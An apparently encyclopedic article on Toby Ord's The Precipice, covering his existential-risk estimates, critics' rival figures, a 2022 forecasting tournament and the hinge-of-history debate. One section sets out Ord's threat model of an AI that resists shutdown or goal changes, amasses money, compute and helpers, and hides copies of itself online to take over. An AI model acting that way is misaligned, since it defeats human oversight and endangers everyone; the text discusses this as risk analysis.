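# The Precipice: Toby Ord's account of our time as a brief era of existential risk

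## From the atomic bomb to the book: why Ord says we live in a brief, dangerous era (1945 to 2020)

Toby Ord, an Australian moral philosopher then at Oxford University, published *The Precipice* with Bloomsbury in March 2020. Ord (2020) argues that humanity gained the power to destroy itself when it set off the first atomic bomb in 1945, that it has not become wise enough to hold that power safely, and that this situation cannot last more than a few centuries. He calls this period the Precipice. His best guess at the chance of irreversible disaster over the next hundred years is one in six. The largest part of that risk, at one in ten, comes from advanced AI with goals that conflict with human values.

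Ord came to the subject late. He had advised the World Health Organization and the World Bank on the ethics of global health. He had also pledged to give away at least a tenth of his income for life, and he founded Giving What We Can, a society for people who make the same pledge. He helped to start effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. At first, the far future seemed to him too abstract to compete with present suffering. He writes that he changed his mind when he saw that the risks were just as real and even more neglected, and that future people may be less able to protect themselves than today's poor.

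### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Extinction is the most obvious case, but he also includes a collapse of civilisation that can never be rebuilt from, and a permanent dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form.

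A catastrophe is existential if it permanently destroys humanity's potential, however many people it kills. Suppose a nuclear war killed nine people in ten, and the survivors took five hundred years to restore cities, science and government. It would be the worst event in history but not an existential catastrophe, because humanity could still have a long future. A world tyranny that killed hardly anyone could qualify if it could never be overthrown. Ord focuses on humanity, but he doesn't mean that only human beings matter. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described humanity as a steward of value, the one species on Earth that can respond to moral argument and act for the others.

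### Where the idea came from

Jim Holt, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in February 2021, traces the worry about human extinction to the 1950s, when Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned that nuclear weapons could bring "universal death". Derek Parfit, later Ord's teacher at Oxford, took up the philosophical question in 1984. In *Reasons and Persons*, he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit guessed that most people would see the bigger moral difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

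Parfit's judgment depends on counting future lives as well as deaths. In a world of seven billion, his 99% war would kill 6.93 billion people, and extinction would kill only 70 million more. But those 70 million are the only possible ancestors of everyone still to come, so their deaths would also prevent all those later lives. Ord's definition keeps Parfit's judgment and extends it to include the 99% war if the survivors can never recover, though not if they do.

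Ord told Fitch that John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) was the first serious attempt to fit the various extinction risks together. He said that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and Oxford colleague, looked beyond extinction in 2002, introducing the idea of existential risk to cover every catastrophe that would irrevocably destroy humanity's potential. Holt also groups Ord with Martin Rees, Britain's astronomer royal, who gave his warning in the title of his 2003 book, *Our Final Hour*.

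Ord took the shape of his story from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The epigraph to Ord's first chapter is a passage in which Sagan imagines many planets where a species discovers science and, in a flash, gains the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations set limits on what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Ord also drew on Sagan's view that people have become powerful without becoming correspondingly wise. Ord himself combined Parfit's account of the stakes, Bostrom's category of existential risk and Sagan's story into one argument, and added numerical estimates of the risks.

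### Why the danger cannot last

Ord's argument starts from how safe humanity used to be. *Homo sapiens* has survived about 2,000 centuries of natural risks such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99^2,000, or about two in a billion. At a risk of one in 2,000 per century, the chance would be about 37%. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises the conclusion as a natural risk that is probably below one in 2,000 per century. Ord's own estimate is about one in 10,000. We can't distinguish these two rates from survival alone, but we can rule out a rate near 1%.

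We have no such record for the dangers people create. Ord describes three great transitions in human power, the Agricultural, Scientific and Industrial Revolutions, and treats the bomb as a fourth at least as important. Within six years of Hiroshima, a single thermonuclear weapon held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War. He argues that from then on, humanity faced a greater threat from itself than from nature. Climate change followed, and engineered diseases and advanced AI are on their way.

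Ord's main evidence that humanity's wisdom has lagged behind its power is the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped warning charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which had lost radio contact and was carrying a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that war might already have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. The political officer agreed. Their agreement would have been enough on any of the other three submarines, but B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

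That was one of several near misses. President Kennedy had agreed in advance to strike Cuba at once if the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane. A Soviet general shot one down that same Saturday, against Khrushchev's explicit orders, but Kennedy decided not to strike. The Americans did not know that the Soviets had brought 158 nuclear warheads to the island, more than 90 of them tactical weapons meant for use against an invasion fleet. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, while his adviser Paul Nitze put it at 10%. Ord takes into account what has come out since and puts it between 10% and 50%.

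He distinguishes that from the chance of humanity ending, which his other estimates imply was much lower. He puts the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse over the whole twentieth century at about one in a hundred. On that estimate, if the crisis alone carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, such a war had at most about a one in ten chance of permanently ending civilisation; if it carried a 50% chance, at most about one in fifty. The episode is strong evidence that a few badly informed people can come close to a catastrophe none of them wants, but much weaker evidence about how often such a catastrophe would be permanent.

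Ord's claim in his introduction that wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all" is also in some tension with his first chapter, which records the spread of rights to women, minorities and the poor, and a turn away from violence as an acceptable part of life. Wisdom is also harder to measure than explosive power, since it has no unit like the megaton. The Cuban Missile Crisis does support the narrower claim that Ord needs, which is that prudence about weapons and new technologies has not kept pace with the technologies themselves.

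If the risk of existential catastrophe is *r* in each century and stays constant, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a risk of one in six, that chance is 83% after one century, 69% after two, 58% after three, 48% after four and about 16% after ten. Here is how that compares with lower rates, including Ord's example of a risk that starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth every century.

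| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 4 centuries | 10 centuries | 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6, constant | 48% | 16% | about 1 in 80 million |
| 1 in 100, constant | 96% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100, then falling by a tenth each century | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000, constant | 99.96% | 99.9% | 99% |

Ord thinks a constant one-in-six risk per century is too optimistic, since the risk should rise each century if humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom. Either way, he concludes that the period must end soon, because humanity will reduce the risk to a sustainable level or destroy itself.

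The reasoning is sound, but the era is brief only because Ord's estimate of the risk is so high. The Notre Dame reviewer suggests that someone more sceptical about such thin evidence might put the risk at one in 1,000 for the coming century. At that rate, the odds of survival would stay above even for some 69,000 years, so the era would not be brief. The arithmetic shows that high risk cannot continue for long, but it doesn't establish whether people can bring the risk down. Some philosophers doubt that growing wisdom would do so.

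### A plan in three stages

If the only good way out is a lasting fall in risk, that fall has to come first. Ord's strategy for humanity therefore begins with what he calls existential security, meaning that existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a commentary on his later chapters, quotes him dividing the work in two. People must *preserve* their potential by dealing with immediate dangers, and *protect* it by building norms and institutions to handle unforeseen ones.

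The table shows why keeping the risk low matters as much as lowering it. Cutting it to 1% per century would be an enormous improvement, but if it stayed there, we would have only another hundred centuries on average, about 5% of the time humanity has already lasted. If the risk then fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be just over 90%. Ord compares this to a fixed budget of risk for all of history, from which each generation must leave some for the next. He thinks a steady decline may be easier than it sounds, because a good institution goes on reducing risk for centuries and because the supply of dangerous new technologies may run out. The commentary adds that a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were tiny enough. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

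The second stage is the long reflection. Once the danger has passed, people would spend perhaps centuries working out what kind of future they want before doing anything they cannot undo. Ord told Fitch that the questions would include how to govern a growing number of settled planets, whether people should alter their bodies and minds, and whether humanity should stay one civilisation or split into many. Nobody would have to take part. In the third stage, achieving humanity's potential, people would act on the answers.

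This ordering lets Ord set aside most disputes in ethics for now. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks he sets aside too much. Many philosophers hold that it is bad to create a miserable life but not good to create a happy one. On that view, nothing offsets the great suffering in a long future, so a peaceful extinction might be better than survival, while a permanent dystopia would be worse than either. The choice of which existential risks to reduce first would then depend on a question Ord's plan postpones. Ord answers that such views may be wrong, and that survival keeps the choice open because later generations could still choose extinction. The reviewer replies that survival can also close options, if it leads to a terrible future that nobody can escape. That seems right, and it means the case for putting safety first is weaker when the risk is extinction than when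 it is dystopia, at least for people who take the asymmetry between happy and miserable lives seriously.

### The ledge, the revolver and the teenager

Ord says he cut academic jargon to reach a wide audience, and he makes much of his argument through the imagery he used instead.

Ord's boldest move is to name the era. "Historians of the future will name this time", he writes, and he proposes calling it the Precipice. The name presents the risk as a historical period on the scale of the Enlightenment, with a start date and an expected end, and gives readers a part to play in it. But future historians can only study this time if humanity survives it, so naming it this way presupposes the survival that Ord's argument leaves uncertain.

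The name comes from an image of travellers who cross a high mountain pass and find that the only way on is a crumbling ledge along a cliff. The image explains why Ord does not ask people to give up technology. Doing so would leave them exposed to natural disasters and keep them from ever reaching the better country ahead. He told Fitch that the precipice is a dangerous stretch to cross, not a cliff to pull back from. In the book's introduction, though, he hopes that "we can pull back from the precipice", which suggests retreat rather than careful progress. The ledge fits his position better, though using it means assuming that the path widens again somewhere.

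Comparing Ord's one-in-six estimate to Russian roulette makes the risk easy to feel and fairly suggests that only a fool would take it twice. But the comparison also makes the estimate seem more precise than Ord claims. The odds in Russian roulette come from counting a revolver's chambers, while his figure is a considered judgement that he plainly says cannot be precise. The comparison also misses his main point, that people can change the risk they face, because nothing the player does changes the revolver's odds.

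Ord's comparison of humanity to an adolescent comes from a calculation. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If that span is scaled to a life of eighty years, humanity, at 200,000 years old, is sixteen, which is old enough to do real damage but not yet prudent. The comparison makes recklessness look like a phase because most teenagers grow up, but species show no such pattern. Humanity's age also depends on the lifespan chosen. Measured against the billion years or so for which Earth may remain habitable, humanity is about six days old, and Ord does write elsewhere of its infancy.

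Ord goes on to treat humanity as a single agent that can be immature and can have "civilizational virtues" such as patience and prudence. This lets him criticise a pattern of behaviour that no individual chose, but it is less clear whether humanity can literally have virtues. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, sets out rival accounts of group virtue. The philosopher Miranda Fricker's account requires the members to jointly commit to an end because it is good, and to reliably achieve it, while a looser account requires only that the group be disposed to act in the right way. Sandberg concludes that a civilisation could be virtuous in principle, but grants that it is contestable whether humanity is coordinated enough today. Ord allows that the language may be no more than a useful way of diagnosing weaknesses. He needs that weaker reading,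 because two governments and a few officers who could not reach one another made the decisions in 1962, rather than humanity as a whole.

### What reviewers admired and resisted

Critics liked the book's writing and range. The Notre Dame reviewer found it hard to put down and called it the best starting place for philosophers who want to work on these questions. Holt found Ord's handling of probability cogent and often counterintuitive. In his December 2020 review, *Defending the far future*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow admired Ord as a "prodigious polymath" and hoped that governments would listen.

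Ord holds that a ban on AI would fail because a few rogue actors could defy it, so he recommends proceeding with caution. Sparrow also objected that rogue actors could defy regulation just as easily whenever it stood in the way of profit or national interest. He worried, too, that a focus on permanent ruin draws attention away from lesser disasters. He took little comfort from Ord's judgment that even 20°C of warming would probably not cause extinction.

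Holt's objection is about how much people today must sacrifice for the future. If one century of civilisation is worth *V* and the risk stays at one in six per century, humanity can expect about six more centuries, worth 6*V*. Permanently halving the risk raises that value to 12*V*, and removing every human-made risk raises it to 10,000*V*. Each gain in safety makes the next one more valuable, so there is always a case for more sacrifice, and the living become "moral slaves" to people who may never exist. Ord denies that anyone should drop everything else they hold dear, and his request is modest, given that the world spends less than a hundredth as much on preventing technological self-destruction as it does on ice cream. That answers the worry for present budgets, but Holt is right that the book lacks a principle for where to stop.

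Sparrow called the book a manifesto, "one might even say, a bible", for the institutes that study such risks. In *The Precipice: a risky review*, Leandro Bellato compared it with the long line of religious and secular prophecies that the end is near, and remarked that critics could find a debt to "manifest destiny" in its vision of humanity's cosmic future. The book resembles those prophecies in that a chosen generation faces a trial that could end in ruin or an almost unlimited future. Bellato nonetheless found Ord surprisingly sober on most of the individual risks.

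Ord anticipates the charge that he is another prophet of doom. In his introduction he denies that the book describes an inevitable arc towards destruction or a morality tale about technological pride, and he thinks humanity will probably come through. He gives a better answer in a passage about progress, where he quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who observed in 1830 that every generation has had people who announced that the best days were over. Ord accepts that pessimists must explain why things should go wrong now, which earlier prophets could seldom do. His explanation is that in 1945 people acquired a means of destroying themselves that no earlier generation had, and that the same progress that doubled lifespans after Macaulay wrote also produced the bomb. Readers can check this reason, and it holds regardless of the poor record of earlier warnings. It explains why the danger is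 new, but judging how large the danger is depends on the estimates.

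## The estimates of one in six and one in ten, and how they were challenged

Ord's two main figures come from a table in his chapter on how the risks combine, where he estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source by 2120. Michael Aird, who worked with the research group Convergence Analysis, copied the entries into a public database in 2020.

| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
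|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
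| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** |

The "other" anthropogenic risks are dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving the century is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

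0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.822

From left to right, the terms stand for AI, the two risks at one in 30, the risk at one in 50, the three at one in 1,000, and natural pandemics and all other natural risks at one in 10,000 each. The calculation gives a 17.8% chance of catastrophe, or about 1 in 5.6, which fits Ord's rounded total. Without AI it gives 8.7%, so AI accounts for about half the risk.

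The risks are probably not independent. Ord guesses that about a tenth of the total risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other, which means that war raises several of the individual risks at once. But dependence can't change the total much, because the total must lie between the largest single estimate, 10%, and the sum of them all, 19%.

### What the numbers mean

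Each entry is a credence, Ord's own degree of belief after weighing what he knows. He tells readers not to take the numbers as "completely objective" and says they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. In the caption, he adds that each could easily be three times higher or lower. For AI, that gives a range from about 3% to 30%.

The evidence behind Ord's estimates varies enormously. Astronomers can track asteroids, but there is no record of civilisations that built advanced AI from which to estimate the risk. For nuclear war, Ord multiplies a 5% chance of a full-scale war this century by a 2% chance that it would end humanity's potential, and gets one in 1,000. His figure for engineered pandemics relies more on a general argument, which he explained in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Natural selection favours germs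 that spread, and killing the host helps them spread only by accident. A weapons programme or a murderous cult could design a disease to kill as many people as possible. Ord attributes little of the risk to scientists who make germs more dangerous for research, since an escaped strain would probably be only somewhat worse than its wild relatives.

Ord's total of one in six also assumes that humanity will recognize these dangers and take serious steps against them. If humanity carried on as usual, he thinks the risk would be about twice as high, or one in three.

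### How Ord reaches one in ten for AI

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his AI figure is roughly the product of two others. He gives a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, they lose control of the future in a bad way:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord takes the 50% from the general view of AI researchers. In a survey he cites, they gave an even chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But when the surveyors asked a smaller group about occupations instead of tasks, the date moved to 2138. Ord's century ends between those dates, so an even chance is a fair reading of the survey, though its answers were unstable.

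The 20% comes from an argument about power. Unlike blackbirds and orangutans, humans control their own future because of their intelligence and their ability to learn and work together. Ord asks what would happen if humans built something that surpassed them in these abilities. He imagines an agent that learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Nobody knows how to write human values into that reward, so the agent would probably end up with goals that differ from ours. It would then have reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals, since either would keep it from achieving its current ones. It would also have reason to gather money, computing power and human helpers.

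Ord thinks an AI could take over without robots. It could begin by hiding copies of itself across the internet. He points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan each started with one person's abilities and came to control a large share of the world's power. People might survive the takeover, but if they could never regain control of their future, it would still be an existential catastrophe.

Ord responds to people who put the chance of keeping control much higher than 80% by pointing out that the researchers working on the problem find it extremely hard and are not that hopeful. That is a reason to doubt high confidence, but it doesn't favour a 20% chance of losing control over 5% or 50%. Ord grants that the case is "far from watertight". He begins with an overall impression and adjusts it as evidence comes in, whereas many sceptics start from a tiny probability and demand hard evidence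 before raising it. When there is little evidence, the starting point largely determines the answer.

Ord plays down this disagreement. A sceptic might put the AI risk at one in 100, but he says it would take little evidence to raise that to one in ten, and that either figure would make AI a key global priority. The arithmetic supports him, since moving from odds of 1:99 to 1:9 takes evidence that is 11 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

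The scope of the one in ten is less clear. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird (2020) points out that Ord mostly describes an AI system seizing power, but also mentions a gradual handover of control to machines and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. If the one in ten excludes the last two, Ord presumably puts the total risk from AI higher than the table suggests.

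### Fodor's much lower figures

James Fodor published a critical review in 2020 that put the risk from unaligned AI at one in 2,000 and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at one in 500,000. Ord's figures are 200 times as high for AI and more than 10,000 times as high for pandemics. Fodor reached his estimates by breaking each disaster into stages and multiplying their probabilities.

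Fodor split the risk from pandemics into five stages. He gave a 1% chance that a germ capable of causing extinction is biologically possible, 10% that people could make it this century, 20% that someone would make and release it, and 10% each that public health measures and medicine would fail to stop it. If about 7,000 survivors are enough for humanity to recover, the pandemic would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people. Fodor argued that very deadly germs tend to make people ill quickly, so they are easier to quarantine, and that developers could hardly test such a weapon without drawing attention. He also thought Ord had neglected how much advances in biology would help defenders.

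These are good reasons to doubt a figure as high as one in 30, although Fodor estimated only the risk of extinction, not of unrecoverable collapse. Fodor did note that epidemics and conquest killed up to 90% of people in parts of Mesoamerica without ending civilisation there.

For AI he accepted Ord's 50% chance that it surpasses humans this century. He then gave 10% each to the chances that it could gain power over humanity, that it would have a reason to, and that the result would be permanent:

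0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

Fodor doubted that intelligence is enough to take over the world. He argued that the dictators in Ord's example mostly captured existing institutions with the help of followers, and that a machine might struggle to inspire the same loyalty or fear. He also argued that Ord assumes an AI would relentlessly maximise a reward, when it might settle for a good enough result, as people often do. He added that an AI that did gain control might later change its goals.

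Ord and Fodor disagree about AI only in those last three stages. Fodor's figures for them multiply to 0.1%, against Ord's 20%, which would require about 58% at each stage. The difference is large, but neither number comes from data, and small changes at each stage compound quickly. The stages are also connected, since an AI with a strong reason to seek power is more likely to get it, and one powerful enough to overcome humanity would probably be hard to remove. Fodor's 10% for permanence therefore looks too low.

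Fodor's complaint about transparency is stronger. Ord says his probabilities "aren't simply an encapsulation" of the arguments in his chapters, because he knows more than he could fit in them. Readers therefore can't tell which piece of evidence would change his number. Fodor told readers not to take his own figures very seriously, but anyone can replace one of his stages and see how the result changes.

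Ord allows that his estimates could be off by a factor of three, but this gap is larger. It also affects his claim that the present era must be brief. If you replace only the two figures Fodor disputes in Ord's table, the total risk falls to 5.6%, or about one in 18. At that constant rate per century, humanity would be more likely than not to survive for twelve centuries, compared with fewer than four at Ord's rate. Almost all the remaining risk would come from the "unforeseen" and "other" entries, which are the hardest to check.

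### Do readers lean too heavily on Ord's numbers?

Aird worried that readers would anchor on Ord's estimates, starting from his numbers and adjusting too little. He admitted that he had moved his own views considerably towards Ord's simply because Ord had thought about the risks for much longer. He also knew of no other source with estimates for so many risks.

That makes agreement hard to interpret. Aird warns in his database that many of the people who made such estimates had probably seen one another's or talked at length, so ten similar estimates may be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. But Ord's book can't have caused all the resemblance, because some of the estimates came before it. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, the participants' median estimates were 19% for human extinction by 2100, 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI and 2% for extinction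 from an engineered pandemic. Will MacAskill, who helped Ord start effective altruism, disagreed with him and put existential risk this century at about 1%.

Ord's warnings about precision don't solve the problem, because people can accept that a number is rough and still use it as their starting point. They can also forget what it measures. Wiblin and colleagues were sympathetic readers who knew Ord well. Yet when they published their interview in the week of the book's release, they listed his AI figure among the topics as an estimate of human extinction, which is narrower than his definition of existential catastrophe.

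### The forecasting tournament of 2022

A better test would ask many people for their estimates and have them argue with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this between June and October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurately predicting near-term events) and 89 experts took part.

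Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged superforecaster groups with expert groups for another round of debate, and finally showed everyone the other groups' reasoning. They offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For some questions they also rewarded people for predicting their peers' answers, because they could not reward a correct forecast of extinction.

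The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and the median expert put it at about 6%. For extinction caused by AI, Longterm Wiki gives medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. It also reports that months of structured debate brought the two groups hardly any closer.

All these figures are below Ord's, but the tournament's figures cover only extinction and leave out outcomes such as an AI takeover that people survive. Ord's estimates also cover a period twenty years longer. In addition, a median doesn't show how high the highest estimates are. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% in July 2019, but the mean was 8%.

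These differences might explain the gap between Ord's 10% for AI and the experts' 3%, but probably not the gap between Ord and the superforecasters. His pandemic figure seems even more open to challenge. Clancy reports that the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered germ would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Ord gives almost the same probability, 3.3%, to a disaster that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. The experts gave the smaller disaster about a 10% chance, which is easier to reconcile with his estimate.

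By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Here are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
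| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk. These findings give little reason to conclude that the experts were right about extinction too.

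The AI results are mainly evidence about how soon very capable systems will arrive. They count against low estimates of risk that depend on slow progress, and they suggest that Ord's 50% was too low. If that figure rose to 100% and his 20% stayed the same, his AI estimate would double to one in five. Fodor's would also double, but only to one in 1,000. Faster progress could also raise the chance of losing control by leaving less time to prepare, but we can't infer by how much from good scores on mathematics tests.

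### Estimates in late 2026

Some people who work on AI safety now give much higher figures than Ord did. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He had been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. His estimate is five times Ord's one in ten, although it covers a narrower outcome. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide whether it happens.

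Irving says his 50% estimate isn't meant to be precise and reflects how many basic questions remain open. But uncertainty alone wouldn't produce 50%, because someone who gave each of Fodor's four stages for AI a 50% chance would arrive at about 6% overall. Irving's estimate therefore also depends on his views about what AI systems could do, what they would want and how people would respond.

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. They call human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. The claim is conditional, since people could stop or find better methods first. They also quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of extinction within twenty years reasonable and on another occasion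 put the risk above 50%.

AI researchers as a whole are divided. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Critics said the questions were slanted towards alarm. Even so, Ord's estimate of one in ten was no longer a fringe view among AI researchers.

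In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Timothy Gowers (2026), a mathematician who had worried more about climate change, says he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety partly because he didn't know how worried he should be. He writes that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is "not an extreme position" in some circles. He is too uncertain to argue for any particular view, but he thinks many common reasons for dismissing the danger, including ones he used to give, already have answers that sceptics need to address. He also notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That calculation counts only people alive today, so it gives a reason to act even to someone who rejects Ord's concern for distant generations.

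Others have become wary of giving numbers at all. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that failure to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and called the figure "kind of a random number". Henry reports that in a 2026 lecture Christiano declined to choose between 5%, 50% and 90%, and said the danger was plausible enough to prepare for in any case. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) is very worried about AI but has some sympathy with critics who think such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. She compares science to a court that excludes some useful evidence so that people with different starting beliefs can still agree on a verdict. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) reviewed how the risks had changed but gave no new figures either.

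## Will the danger pass? The dispute over the time of perils

Ord's arithmetic shows that a high level of risk can't last long, but not whether the period will end in safety or ruin. The hopeful answer, which philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis after Sagan's phrase, is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Much of the case for putting existential risk ahead of other causes depends on this hypothesis.

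### Is this the most influential time in history?

Parfit wrote in 2011, "We live during the hinge of history." MacAskill questioned this in a 2019 blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and again in a book chapter, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He defined the influence of a time as the expected good a person can do by spending a given amount of resources then instead of investing them. He doubts that people alive today are among the million or so most influential people who will ever live.

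A time of high risk isn't necessarily a time of high influence, because people might face a grave danger and be unable to do anything about it. The danger might be greater in 2300, so that money would do more good then. Or it might stay high forever, in which case humanity probably has a short future and saving it is worth less. Influence also depends on knowledge, since a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history had no way to know it. Whether people have unusual influence today matters in practice because a fund that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries. Someone who cares mainly about the far future therefore needs a special reason to spend now.

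MacAskill's main argument starts from the premise that, before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If 100 trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, you would need evidence about ten million times as likely if you are among them as if you are not. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance gives a factor of about three, and the arguments of Sagan, Bostrom and Ord are informal. MacAskill also calls the claim "fishy". You should suspect reasoning that puts you at the centre of history, just as you should suspect the shuffling if a shuffled deck comes out in perfect order.

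MacAskill also argues that an educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and had no idea how long humanity might last, would have done better to pass money on to us. If knowledge keeps growing, we should pass our money on too. He does see signs that the present is unusual, since humanity still lives on one planet and its economy is growing at a rate that can't last. In his 2019 post, he put the probability that this is the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%.

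Ord replied in the comments under the post that the argument depends mostly on the starting probability and that MacAskill had chosen the wrong one. Extinction can happen only once, and an early extinction rules out everything later, so early centuries are more likely than late ones to be decisive. He suggested Laplace's rule of succession. If an event with an unknown constant rate hasn't happened in *n* periods, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next one at 1/(*n* + 2). After 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*, that is about one in 2,000. Ord would rather count lives than centuries, and about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. On that basis, the chance for the coming century is about one in 20, or one in 40 on a variant he prefers, and quite ordinary evidence could raise it above 10%.

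MacAskill objected that the same rule would make the first person who ever lived give even odds to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. He also pointed out that the answer changes if you start counting from the Industrial Revolution. Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one later. He objected that MacAskill's method would have us treat extinction in the next century as almost impossible before anyone has examined the dangers.

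Ord and MacAskill were partly answering different questions, as MacAskill noticed. Ord's starting probability is for a decisive event happening soon, and MacAskill's is for money doing more good now than at any other time. Ord's account of the Precipice needs only the first. MacAskill kept his conclusion in the chapter and called Ord's proposal a red herring. Mogensen (2022) criticised both of MacAskill's arguments in *The hinge of history hypothesis* and found unresolved ambiguities in his definition of influence. But no choice of starting probability can show that humanity will be safe if it gets through the Precipice.

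### What one safer century is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges what he calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. He grants that existential risk this century is about 20%, that future lives count as much as present ones, and that people should maximise expected value. He argues that high risk undermines the thesis, though most people assume the opposite.

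He begins with a Simple Model that comes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, the risk in every century is *r*, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*i*</sup>, so the expected value of the future is:

*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% the future is worth 4*v*, and at 0.1% it is worth 999*v*.

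Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave all later risk as it was. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If humanity does survive, it gets this century and the whole future after it, worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth:

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The level of risk cancels out, so halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When risk is high there is more to remove, but a humanity saved this time will probably perish soon afterwards. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only *v*, which is the value of billions of lives but isn't astronomical. Thorstad points out that cutting the risk by one trillionth might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

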